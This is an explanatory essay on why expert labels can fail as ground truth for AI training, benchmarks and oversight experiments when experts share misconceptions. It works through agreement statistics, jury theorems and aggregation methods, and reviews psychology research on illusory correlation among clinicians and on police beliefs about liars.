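# When domain experts share lay misconceptions: what counts as ground truth for AI oversight

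## Ground truth, expert labels and AI oversight

Developers train and test many AI systems against answers that experts supply. For example, a radiologist outlines the tumour on a scan, or a physicist writes an exam question and its solution. Developers who rely on these answers assume that experts know better than people without training, which is often true. In some fields, though, experts share *lay misconceptions*, which are false beliefs or regular mistakes in reasoning that are common among people without training in the field. Experts who share a misconception can all give the same wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to alert the developer to the error.

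Suppose a police force has 1,000 interview clips. In each, one person says where they were on a certain night, and 500 of these people are lying. Ten experienced detectives label every clip "lying" or "truthful". Like many real officers, all ten believe that liars avoid eye contact, so they mark "lying" whenever the speaker looks away. In these clips, though, gaze is unrelated to lying, since 40% of the liars and 40% of the honest speakers look away. The detectives therefore label 200 liars and 200 honest people as lying, and the remaining 300 of each as truthful. They agree with one another about all 1,000 clips but are right about only 500, which is no better than chance. A model trained on their labels becomes very good at detecting averted gaze and scores 100% against those labels.

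The *ground truth* of a clip is whether the person in it was lying, which is the fact its label should record. A *reference answer* is the answer counted as correct in a dataset or experiment, even if it is wrong. An *expert label* is a reference answer from one or more people the developers chose for their expertise. *Outcome data* are records of what happened afterwards, such as a death, a reoffence or, in the detectives' case, a confession the following month.

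People often don't distinguish ground truth from expert labels. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), for example, scores models against "ground-truth labels provided by human expert annotators". Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the phrase "ground truth", as far as the archives allow, to military reconnaissance in the 1960s, where it meant the actual state of the terrain beneath an airborne sensor. The confusion mattered less there because somebody could go and look at the terrain. Woodhouse thought the phrase claimed too much even in that setting, because a surveyor has what measurement theory calls an "accepted reference value", a figure from a method that people trust more than the one being tested.

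### Where expert labels enter AI work

Developers first use expert labels as training data. *REALM* (2026) proposes a way to train language models on unreliable labels. In its formal setup, the developer sees a label for each question from annotator *i*, who matches the true label with probability β*ᵢ*, but never sees the true label. Standard training ignores who gave each label, so the language model learns the errors of the weaker annotators.

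How much harm this does depends on the pattern of the errors. A model learns little from scattered mistakes, but it can learn a regular mistake as a rule. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points out that training rewards a model for fitting such a rule; a student model trained on a weaker teacher's labels avoids some of the teacher's errors, but not all. A rule based on averted gaze is very easy to learn. Pooling many labellers' answers does not necessarily help. In a field experiment on the labelling platform DiagnosUs, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labellers missed positive cases when these were rare, and that this bias carried over into the combined labels.

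Experts' misconceptions can enter at a second point, reward, when developers score a model's answers and adjust the model towards the ones that score well. Developers can often score software by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis, so AI companies pay professionals to define good work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes workers who write an ideal answer to a question and then a detailed list of what makes it ideal. Other experts check the automated scorers. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of systems that score computer-using agents, three computer-science graduate students judged each recorded attempt independently, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. This process would miss a mistake that all three students made, because there would be no disagreement to settle. *Thomson* (2026) recommends a procedure for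 raising agreement among experts before their "gold labels" are used to check an automated judge. The ten detectives already agree, so they would satisfy this procedure without correcting their shared misconception.

Experts also write the answer keys of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, and these keys contain many errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited several benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many disciplines. They removed 86 of its 202 text-only physics questions because of a wrong answer, an ambiguity or a missing assumption. They checked only the questions that one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, failed on every attempt, so the remaining questions may contain more errors. The model scored 47.3% on the original set and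 78.7% on the questions that remained. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic correction of the same exam, cites a 2025 estimate that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

Most of these look like slips by individual question-writers, which other physicists could catch because they had not made the same mistakes. They are evidence that expert answer keys contain errors, but only weak evidence of misconceptions shared by a whole field. The same caution applies to *DeepFact* (2026), in which PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports. Each had a first-author publication in the area, and full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists were right on 60.8% of the claims for which the researchers already had answers. The paper attributes the errors to limited time and the complexity of the claims.

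A faulty key can make a score too high or too low. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) simulated the effect for satellite maps, using a classifier that finds 85% of the water in a landscape. With a key that missed just under 5% of the water, the classifier appeared to find nearly 89% if its errors tended to fall in the same places as the key's, but appeared worse than it was if the two sets of errors were unrelated. The detectives' model is the extreme case of overlapping errors, since it makes exactly the same errors as the key, and a true accuracy of 50% shows up as 100%.

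Finally, expert labels are used in research on oversight. In everyday deployment, oversight means that people monitor an AI system and step in when necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts domain experts who evaluate outputs among these people. *Scalable oversight*, the harder version, refers to methods that help people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. An early definition, from 2016, concerned making good use of limited human attention, while one from 2022 emphasized systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes both, found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The evidence therefore comes mostly from experiments. In one common design, called sandwiching, non-experts oversee a model and experts supply the reference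 answers.

If the experts share the non-experts' mistake, such an experiment will count the mistake as success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the broader problem as open, calling for oversight that stays reliable "even when systemic errors from humans are present". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that "human approval does not indicate correctness" on research tasks that people judge badly.

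### Three things that can go wrong with an expert

"Misconception" covers at least three different failings, and the remedies differ.

The detectives mistakenly believe that liars look away more than other people do.

A detective can also have every fact right and reason badly from them. Imagine a device that measures strain in the voice. It flags 80% of liars and 20% of honest speakers, and in a new batch of interviews only one speaker in ten is lying. The device flags a man. How likely is it that he lied? Many people would answer 80%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

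P(lying | flag) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

Among 1,000 such speakers, the device flags 80 liars and 180 honest people, so most of the people it flags are honest. A detective who says a flagged person has an 80% chance of lying has confused the share of liars the device flags with the share of flagged people who lie.

Experts may also simply lack predictive skill. When asked which suspects will offend again within two years, the detectives may do no better than laypeople, even if they believe nothing false about crime and break no rule of probability. Their experience may never have taught them which signs matter, or no visible sign may predict reoffending. "Misconception" describes this only loosely, because the false belief, if there is one, is the detectives' or the developer's belief that experience has made the detectives good at prediction.

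A fact sheet might correct the belief about gaze, but it wouldn't help the detective with the voice device, who already has the facts and needs help with the arithmetic. There may be nothing to teach about reoffending.

### How a researcher can know that experts are wrong

Anyone who says that the experts are wrong needs a way to determine the answer without relying on those experts' opinions. There are four such ways.

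1. The answer was *known by construction*: the researcher fixed it in advance. She tells half the speakers to lie, films them all, and then shows the clips to detectives. The answers are certain, at a price. A volunteer lying on instruction may not behave like a suspect with something to lose.
2. A rule fixes the answer. Given the figures for the voice device, 31% is correct, and nobody has to find out what the flagged man really did. A derivation does the same work in physics, which is how auditors could overrule the people who wrote the exam questions.
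3. An irrelevant detail changed the judgement. Two groups of detectives see the same clip, with a different case number in the corner. If the number shifts the labels, some of them are wrong, though the experiment does not reveal which.
4. The event came to pass, or failed to. A detective predicts that a suspect will skip bail, and the suspect turns up in court. One event can settle a flat prediction, but not a probability: a man with a stated 30% chance of reoffending who does reoffend has refuted nobody. For that the researcher needs many forecasts.

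Checking whether experts apply their rules consistently and ignore irrelevant details is attractive because it requires no access to the facts of the case. But these checks would completely miss the ten detectives' error, because each detective applies the gaze rule the same way every time and ignores the case number. A researcher could flip the labels by editing a clip so that the speaker looks into the camera, but this would prove an error only to someone who already knows that gaze is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

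*JevBench* (2026) tested the consistency of 21 openly released AI models against 50 laws of probability and choice, without any reference answers. A dummy that gave uniform answers, whatever the question, was more consistent than every model, yet its accuracy was no better than chance. Inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong, but a consistent set of answers may still be entirely wrong. Someone who always applies the rule that liars avert their gaze can be consistent, so exposing the error requires finding out who actually lied.

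### Whether every ground truth is a human construction

All this assumes there is a fact for the experts to be wrong about, and not everyone is comfortable with that framing. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) use "ground truth" as a countable noun in their conference paper *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*. In their usage, a dataset holds *a* ground truth, one of many that its makers could have produced for the same task.

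Before anyone can make a labeling mistake, someone has to decide what the problem is, which instruments and people to trust, and what categories to allow. Different decisions yield different labels. One team sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and trained a model that reached 74% accuracy; with the same pixels grouped into 5 broader classes, a new model reached 92%. Which set of classes is right depends on what the map is for. A widely used mushroom dataset took its labels from a field guide and put every species of unknown edibility under "poisonous". Researchers have since treated "edible" and "poisonous" as the truth, though the data no longer show which mushrooms were of unknown edibility.

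On this view, even direct measurement depends on human judgment, because people choose the sensor and where to point it. Collecting more data would not remove that dependence, because it involves more choices. Developers tend to treat experts as oracles or neutral sensors, yet radiologists disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings.

Taken to its limit, the argument applies even to how the interview clips are labeled, before any detective sees them. Somebody chose to use two labels when "evasive" could have been a third. Somebody also has to decide whether a man is lying if he truthfully describes half his evening and leaves out the rest. Even a researcher who tells volunteers to lie has decided that a falsehood told on request counts as a lie. On this view, every accuracy figure depends on such choices, and the people who make them should explain them to the reader.

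In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated conversations for empathy and mostly agreed. Their disagreements were reasonable, and the paper concludes that expert annotations "should not be treated as ground truth" in that setting. Instead, it compares how closely models and experts agree.

On factual questions, a label can be wrong even when everyone agrees on it. Högberg and colleagues' own examples depend on this. They describe a catalogue that counted a Martian crater as fresh only if images existed from both before and after the impact, and they remark that "some genuinely fresh impacts" probably ended up under "not fresh". The date of an impact doesn't depend on how anyone defines "fresh", so this is more than a disagreement between two definitions. Likewise, a mushroom's effect on the liver doesn't depend on how people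 define "edible" and "poisonous".

The paper's case against treating experts as oracles also depends on their answers varying, but the ten detectives all give the same answer. Its advice to build several ground truths and compare them would not expose the gaze rule if every team of labellers believed in it. The disagreement shrinks once reference answers are distinguished from the facts. Högberg and colleagues use "ground truth" to mean a set of reference answers, which people do construct and which can still be factually wrong.

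Tying truth to agreement would not make the detectives right either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, C. S. Peirce proposed that true beliefs are those that people will accept "at the end of inquiry". Ten officers who agree on the gaze rule but have never checked it are far from that point.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the assumption into an equation borrowed from survey research:

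Y*ᵢⱼₜ* = μ*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*

Here Y is the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*, and μ is the item's true label. The other terms are errors due to the item's difficulty (β), the annotator's stable habits (ρ), and passing causes such as fatigue (σ). For matters of interpretation, the model lets the true label differ between annotators. Under the proposed test, a single true label suits a task if annotators mostly err on the same hard items, but not if stable differences between annotators dominate.

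Chew and colleagues tried the single-truth version on 500 pairs of sentences, with four annotators judging whether one sentence followed from the other. Because nobody observes μ, they used the inferred consensus in its place and counted every departure from it as an error. The consensus is a fair substitute when mistakes are scattered. But the ten detectives all make the same mistakes, so this method would find no errors in their labels for 1,000 clips, even though 500 of those labels are wrong.

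## Why agreement among experts does not show that they are right

Researchers who study measurement distinguish *reliability* from *validity*. Labels are reliable if different people give the same clip the same label, and valid if they match the fact they are meant to record. The ten detectives' labels were perfectly reliable but had no validity. Developers tend to report reliability because they can measure it by hiring a second expert, whereas measuring validity requires knowing the ground truth.

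Low agreement among experts shows that some of them are often wrong. If two detectives disagree about 40 clips out of 100, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has made 20 or more mistakes. High agreement does not guarantee that either has made few mistakes.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people will agree on some cases by luck. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, describes a panel that judged whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of the cases. Two reviewers who tossed coins would have agreed on 50%, and two who called 80% of the operations appropriate at random would have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Without knowing how many operations the panel called appropriate, a reader could not tell whether its ratings had any validity.

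Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of cases on which two people agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The ten detectives were an extreme case, so consider a milder one. In a new batch of clips, half the speakers are lying and liars really do look away more often, so that the gaze rule gives the right answer on 70 clips in every 100. Each detective follows the rule 95% of the time and departs from it at random otherwise, perhaps through fatigue. A detective is right when he follows the rule and it works, or departs from it and it fails:

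0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

Two detectives agree when both follow the rule or both depart from it, which happens on about 90% of clips (0.95² + 0.05²). They label half the clips as lies, so they would agree on 50% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.81, which most developers would be pleased with.

Kappa can also measure validity if one of the two sets of labels is the truth. Prelec, Seung and McCoy used it to compare people's answers with known facts in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Against the truth, each detective's kappa is only (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36.

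Suppose two other judges are also right 68% of the time, but their errors are independent. They would agree on only 56% of clips, and their kappa would be about 0.13. A formula in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, another York teaching page, gives the same kappa. A developer who picked the panel with the higher kappa would wrongly pick the detectives.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual reason for hiring several experts is that their mistakes should cancel out. Dietrich and List (2026) retell the best-known example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox at an English agricultural fair, and in 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the median guess was 1,207 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198. Individual guesses were much further off on average, but some were too high and others too low. A few absurd guesses also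 barely move the median. But taking the median doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If everyone had guessed 100 pounds higher, the median would have been 1,307.

For yes-or-no questions, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. Suppose that each of *n* judges, with *n* odd, is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

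C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the panel grows, because the share of correct votes settles ever closer to *p* and so rarely falls below half. If *p* is below one half, adding judges makes the majority worse.

If nine independent judges were each as accurate as the detectives, their majority vote would be right on about 87% of clips. Voting barely improves the detectives' accuracy. The majority of nine detectives nearly always follows the gaze rule, so, like the rule, it is right on about 70% of clips.

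| | Detectives who share the gaze rule | Judges with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement between two judges | 90% | 56% |
| Kappa between two judges | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of a majority of 9 | 70% | 87% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 25 | 70% | 97% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 101 | 70% | over 99.9% |

The detectives' errors are not independent. If one detective has mislabelled a clip, the probability that a second has mislabelled it too is about 85%, whereas for the independent judges it stays at 32%. This can happen even if the detectives have never spoken to each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace the problem to what causes the votes. Condorcet's condition requires that the latest common cause of all the votes is the fact in question, such as whether the defendant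 is guilty. In many expert panels, and arguably in every courtroom, the latest common cause is a body of evidence that everyone has seen. The detectives all watch the same clip and notice the same averted eyes, so when the eyes mislead one detective, they tend to mislead the others too.

If we hold fixed where the speaker looked, the detectives are independent, because their departures from the rule are random. But on the 30 clips in 100 where gaze misleads, each detective is right just 5% of the time, so Condorcet's theorem predicts that a larger panel will do worse on those clips. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence, are generally in tension. The detectives satisfy one condition or the other, depending on how we describe the case, but never both.

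### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated answers contain. If the errors of *n* judges all have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A panel of *m* independent judges would have variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

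*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the detectives, *r* is about 0.78, so nine of them are equivalent to 1.2 independent judges. As the number of detectives grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, or about 1.3, so adding more detectives with the same belief would never amount to two independent judges.

Developers now often use panels of language models instead of people as judges, and two recent studies measured how much the panel members' errors overlap.

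In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors was right on about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

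Kohli's reference answers came from the majority of 100 human annotators, so any mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. But the models' errors were just as correlated on RewardBench, which has fixed reference answers for which of two responses is better.

More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from three different companies on 400 RewardBench items. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Human experts from different police forces or hospitals could easily have the same problem if they all learned from the same textbooks.

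A panel's effective number measures how much independent information it provides, not how often it is right. In the same experiment, a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had an effective number of 3.8 judges, and its majority was right on 91.5% of items. The three leading models had an effective number of 1.4 but were right on 93.3%.

Applying the formula to expert labels requires knowing which answers are wrong, because *r* is a correlation between errors. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

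### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Statisticians have long tried to do without such examples. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of doctors when nobody knew the correct answers, and developers still use it to combine labels. A typical run goes as follows:

1. Take the majority label for each clip as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each label when the provisional answer is "lying" and when it is "truthful".
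3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

This works well if annotators make errors independently of one another among clips with the same true answer. The method searches for a hidden division of the clips into two groups that would explain the labels as the result of such independent errors, and treats that division as the truth.

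In the detectives' clips, the division that fits the labels is between speakers who looked away and speakers who didn't. When a speaker looked away, each detective says "lying" 95% of the time, and the exceptions are random. The method would therefore estimate each detective's accuracy at about 95%, when it is really 68%. Refining the algorithm would not help, because nine experts who really were right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would produce the same pattern of labels.

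The problem gets worse if a tenth detective joins who can always tell when someone is lying. Her labels would match the gaze rule on only 70% of clips, so the method would estimate her accuracy at about 70%, below everyone else's, and give her votes less weight. A developer who dropped annotators for disagreeing with their colleagues would drop her first.

Correlated errors also reduce the method's accuracy in practice. On Kohli's sentence pairs, it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. On another dataset, it did slightly better than the majority vote, 89.5% against 88.7%, but fell far short of what independent judges would have achieved.

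### Asking experts to predict one another's answers

Prelec and colleagues proposed asking each person to answer a question and to predict how other people will answer it. Their rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be outnumbered. Suppose 60% of people would say yes in the actual world, where the answer is no, and 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia was the capital. People who don't know which world they are in will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. Only 60% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it.

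Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Some of the respondents were experts, including 25 dermatologists who judged photographs of skin lesions that had already been biopsied. In the study of art professionals, the panel did worse than its individual members. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works were rare, and a majority vote counts that shared assumption once for every person who holds it. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting an "expensive" verdict with about 25% of the votes.

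In all these cases, someone on the panel had useful information that the others lacked. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) says the rule is appealing because it recovers the truth even when experts are in the minority. For example, one detective in five might have a better cue than gaze and expect to be outvoted. When an honest man looks away, about 80% of the panel might say "lying", although the panel predicted an average of 92%. The rule would correctly select "truthful" because more people chose it than the panel predicted.

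Without an informed minority, the surprisingly popular method has no better-informed answer to pick out. The gaze-followers still split 95 to 5, but the 5% are slips in applying the gaze rule. If the detectives predict that 90% of their colleagues will follow that rule, the surprisingly popular answer is the one gaze suggests, which is right on 70% of clips. If they predict 99%, the surprisingly popular answer is the slip on every clip, which is right on 30%. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees only the best answer given the respondents' evidence, which can be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

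### Alarms based on logical consistency

A more modest approach is to look for proof that something has gone wrong, without trying to recover the right answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect. A developer chooses a minimum accuracy for each type of answer. A program then checks the possible answer keys and raises an alarm if none of them would let every expert meet the standard.

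In one of the paper's examples, a group of human graders and GPT-4, a language model, each compared the same 25 pairs of chatbot responses. The human graders chose the first response 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. Suppose the developer requires both graders to be right on at least 90% of the pairs in which the first response was better, and likewise for the second and for ties. GPT-4 can meet this standard only if there were at most 3 real ties and at most 4 pairs in which the first response was better. The second response must then have been better in at least 18 pairs, and the human graders can have been right on at most 10 of those. At least one grader therefore falls short of the standard, which triggers the alarm, but the alarm does not show which one.

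This proof requires no knowledge of chatbots and no assumption that errors are independent, which is an advantage over Dawid and Skene's method. But it works only when the detectives disagree. The ten detectives gave identical labels, so those labels are one possible answer key, and under that key all ten are perfect. Even the strictest standard would not set off the alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel writes that logical consistency "can never detect that classifiers agreeing in their answers are incorrect".

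### Research that treats disagreement as information

Many researchers now argue that developers should stop treating disagreement as a defect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and concludes that majority voting often silences minority views, particularly on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. In one study it cites, changing the members of a simulated jury changed 14% of the toxicity verdicts. The paper also criticizes kappa and similar measures of agreement because a developer can raise the score by removing annotators who dissent.

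That last criticism also applies to the detectives, as the case of the tenth detective showed. Otherwise, the review is concerned with developers who impose a single answer where people reasonably differ, whereas the detectives sincerely agree on a single false answer. Keeping every label would preserve only the gaze rule and some slips. Recruiting a more varied panel, which the review favours, would help only if some of its members did not share the false belief.

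Disagreement is still worth measuring where it exists, as it does among the physicians who graded answers for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how it can distort comparisons between experts and machines. If two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, even a coin toss will match one of them. The paper compares three radiologists with AI models on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority answer of five other radiologists as the reference. One task was to say whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube. Where the five had split three to two, the three radiologists matched the reference answer 67% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 matched it 62%. Where the five were unanimous, the figures were 98% and 72%.

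Elangovan and colleagues recommend grouping test cases by how far the experts agreed and giving most weight to the cases with high agreement. This is sensible when disagreement marks the doubtful cases, and they limit their argument to subjective questions on which the majority's answer counts as correct. If experts shared an error on a factual question, the same procedure would give most weight to clips on which all nine detectives had followed the gaze rule. On those clips, a model that identified every liar would score 70%, while one that only measured gaze would score 100%.

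## False beliefs that clinicians and police share with the public

The ten detectives are fictional, and no real panel agrees as completely as they do, but psychologists have found real professionals who share false beliefs with the public. Two well-studied examples are clinicians who interpret patients' drawings and police officers who judge whether someone is lying.

### What clinicians saw in drawings and inkblots

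In the Draw-a-Person test, a clinician asks the patient to draw a person on a blank sheet of paper. The test is called projective because it assumes that people put something of their personality into an open-ended task. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) cites a survey in which this test and the Rorschach inkblot test were the two most widely used psychological tests.

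In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms or traits. The clinicians largely agreed with one another. *Illusory Correlation*, by Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, reports that 91% said unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness and 82% said a large or emphasized head indicated intelligence. The test's manuals listed similar signs, but many earlier studies had looked for these relationships and failed to find them.

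The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had also been asked about. The Chapmans assigned the statements to the drawings at random, so no feature of the drawings was linked to any symptom.

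Afterwards, the students reported the same relationships between features and symptoms as the clinicians, such as unusual eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with concern about manliness. The students in the first experiment saw each drawing for 30 seconds. The effect was just as strong in later experiments, when the Chapmans repeated the viewing on three consecutive days or let students study each drawing for as long as they wished.

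Their 1969 study used the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots. It examined supposed signs of homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association then wrongly classed as a mental disorder. An overwhelming majority of clinicians named certain responses as signs, including references to the anus, genitals and feminine clothing. The Chapmans again gave students materials in which these responses were unrelated to the descriptions of the patients, and the students again "saw" the signs the clinicians had named.

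The random pairing proves that the students were wrong, because the Chapmans had fixed the answer in advance. The clinicians were describing real patients, so the evidence that they were wrong comes instead from the earlier studies of real drawings. The student experiments give us reason to doubt that the clinicians' agreement came from experience, because people with no experience gave the same answers. They also show how a clinician could sincerely report seeing a pattern that was never there.

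### How experience can confirm a false belief

The Chapmans called this error *illusory correlation*. It occurs when people report a relationship between two things that are unrelated, less closely related than reported, or related in the opposite direction. In these studies, the errors matched associations between the meanings of words. People readily associate suspicion with watchful eyes and intelligence with the head, and they mistake these associations for something they have observed.

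Suppose a clinician has tested 100 patients, of whom 40 are suspicious of other people and 30 drew unusual eyes:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual eyes | 12 | 18 |
| Ordinary eyes | 28 | 42 |

Of the 30 patients who drew unusual eyes, 12 (40%) are suspicious. Of the 70 who drew ordinary eyes, 28 (also 40%) are suspicious. Drawing unusual eyes is therefore unrelated to suspiciousness in this group, but the clinician can see this only by comparing all four numbers. Watts and colleagues explain that people rely mostly on the top-left cell, here the suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes, because cases that fit an expectation are memorable and non-events are not. After 1,000 patients, the clinician would have about 120 such cases and could feel much more certain without having better evidence.

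King and Koehler (2000) tested the role of meaning more directly in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, using graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. They collected 40 handwritten copies of the same recipe and paired each at random with an invented personality profile. Then 78 students studied the pairs for 15 minutes and judged which handwriting features went with which traits. A separate group of 80 students, who knew nothing about the handwriting, rated how similar words such as "fast" and "impulsive" are in meaning.

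The ratings of meaning accounted for 47% of the variation in the average judgments. King and Koehler also made a second version of the materials with every personality score reversed, which reversed any accidental relationship in the first. Students who relied on what they saw should have reached opposite conclusions from the two versions, or found no relationship in either. Instead, the average judgments from the two versions correlated at 0.83.

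In a second experiment, King and Koehler built in near-perfect correlations (0.98) between handwriting and personality. For some students, these contradicted graphologists' claims, so that people with large handwriting were modest rather than egotistical. Even after allowing for the true correlations, the students' judgments leaned towards the graphologists' claims. An intuitive but false sign can therefore distort how people see a valid one, as well as adding a mistake of its own. King and Koehler suggest that people use meaning to decide which relationships to look for, and may never consider the others.

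Graphology is another case where a shared belief can produce agreement without accuracy. In studies that King and Koehler cite, graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting correlated with one another at 0.42 on average, and untrained people's at 0.30. Such interpretations correlated with the writers' personalities at about 0.12 at most, and poorly designed studies may have inflated that figure.

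Professional training does not reliably prevent the error. In 1976 Dowling and Graham tested students on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire with ten main scales. They paired the scale names with ten descriptions of behaviour, such as frequent complaints about health, so that no description appeared with one scale more often than another. Undergraduates reported a relationship for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine. This does not show that the course taught the graduate students falsehoods, since some of what they had learned may be true of real patients, but they reported seeing it in materials where it was absent.

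Some evidence suggests that clinicians make similar errors in practice. In *School psychologists' diagnoses of learning disabilities*, Gnys, Willis and Faust (1995) gave nationally certified school psychologists case files that mixed relevant and irrelevant information, and found that they tended to base their diagnoses on false beliefs. Clinicians have also used projective tests where mistakes can do serious harm. Scientific American's *What's Wrong with This Picture?* lists their use in predicting violence by people on parole, in custody disputes, and in investigating whether a child has been sexually abused.

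### What police officers and the public believe about liars

The belief that liars look away is common almost everywhere. In each of 58 countries, researchers asked 20 men and 20 women how they could tell when people were lying. Averted gaze was mentioned by 64% of respondents and was the most common answer in 51 of the countries. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* (Vrij and Fisher, 2020) discusses this survey alongside a study of 99 British police officers, 73% of whom named averted gaze. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so the gap between 64% and 73% means little, but most of the officers clearly shared the popular belief.

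The evidence on Dutch officers is more mixed. In *Strong, but Wrong*, Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016) asked 95 police officers and 104 undergraduates an open question about which cues are good for detecting lies. The officers were detectives or professional interrogators with an average of 22 years' experience. Only 23% of them mentioned averted gaze, compared with 52% of the students. The officers also mentioned contradictions, a valid cue, more often than the students did (32% against 9%).

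This is some evidence that professionals can do better than the public. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect Dutch interrogation training, which advises officers not to judge credibility from behaviour. Still, 78% of the cues officers named were nonverbal, compared with 92% for students, and 27% of officers wrote only that they looked at "behaviour", by which some may have meant gaze. The students were also 25 years younger on average and mostly women, while most of the officers were men, so police work may not explain all of the difference.

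Prisoners are an exception. Vrij and Fisher report that they are generally less likely than professionals or laypeople to believe that liars look nervous. In one study, non-prisoners thought that liars move their hands and bodies more, whereas prisoners thought that lying and movement were unrelated. The next set of findings shows that the prisoners were closer to the truth, but a developer looking for experts on lying would probably not hire them.

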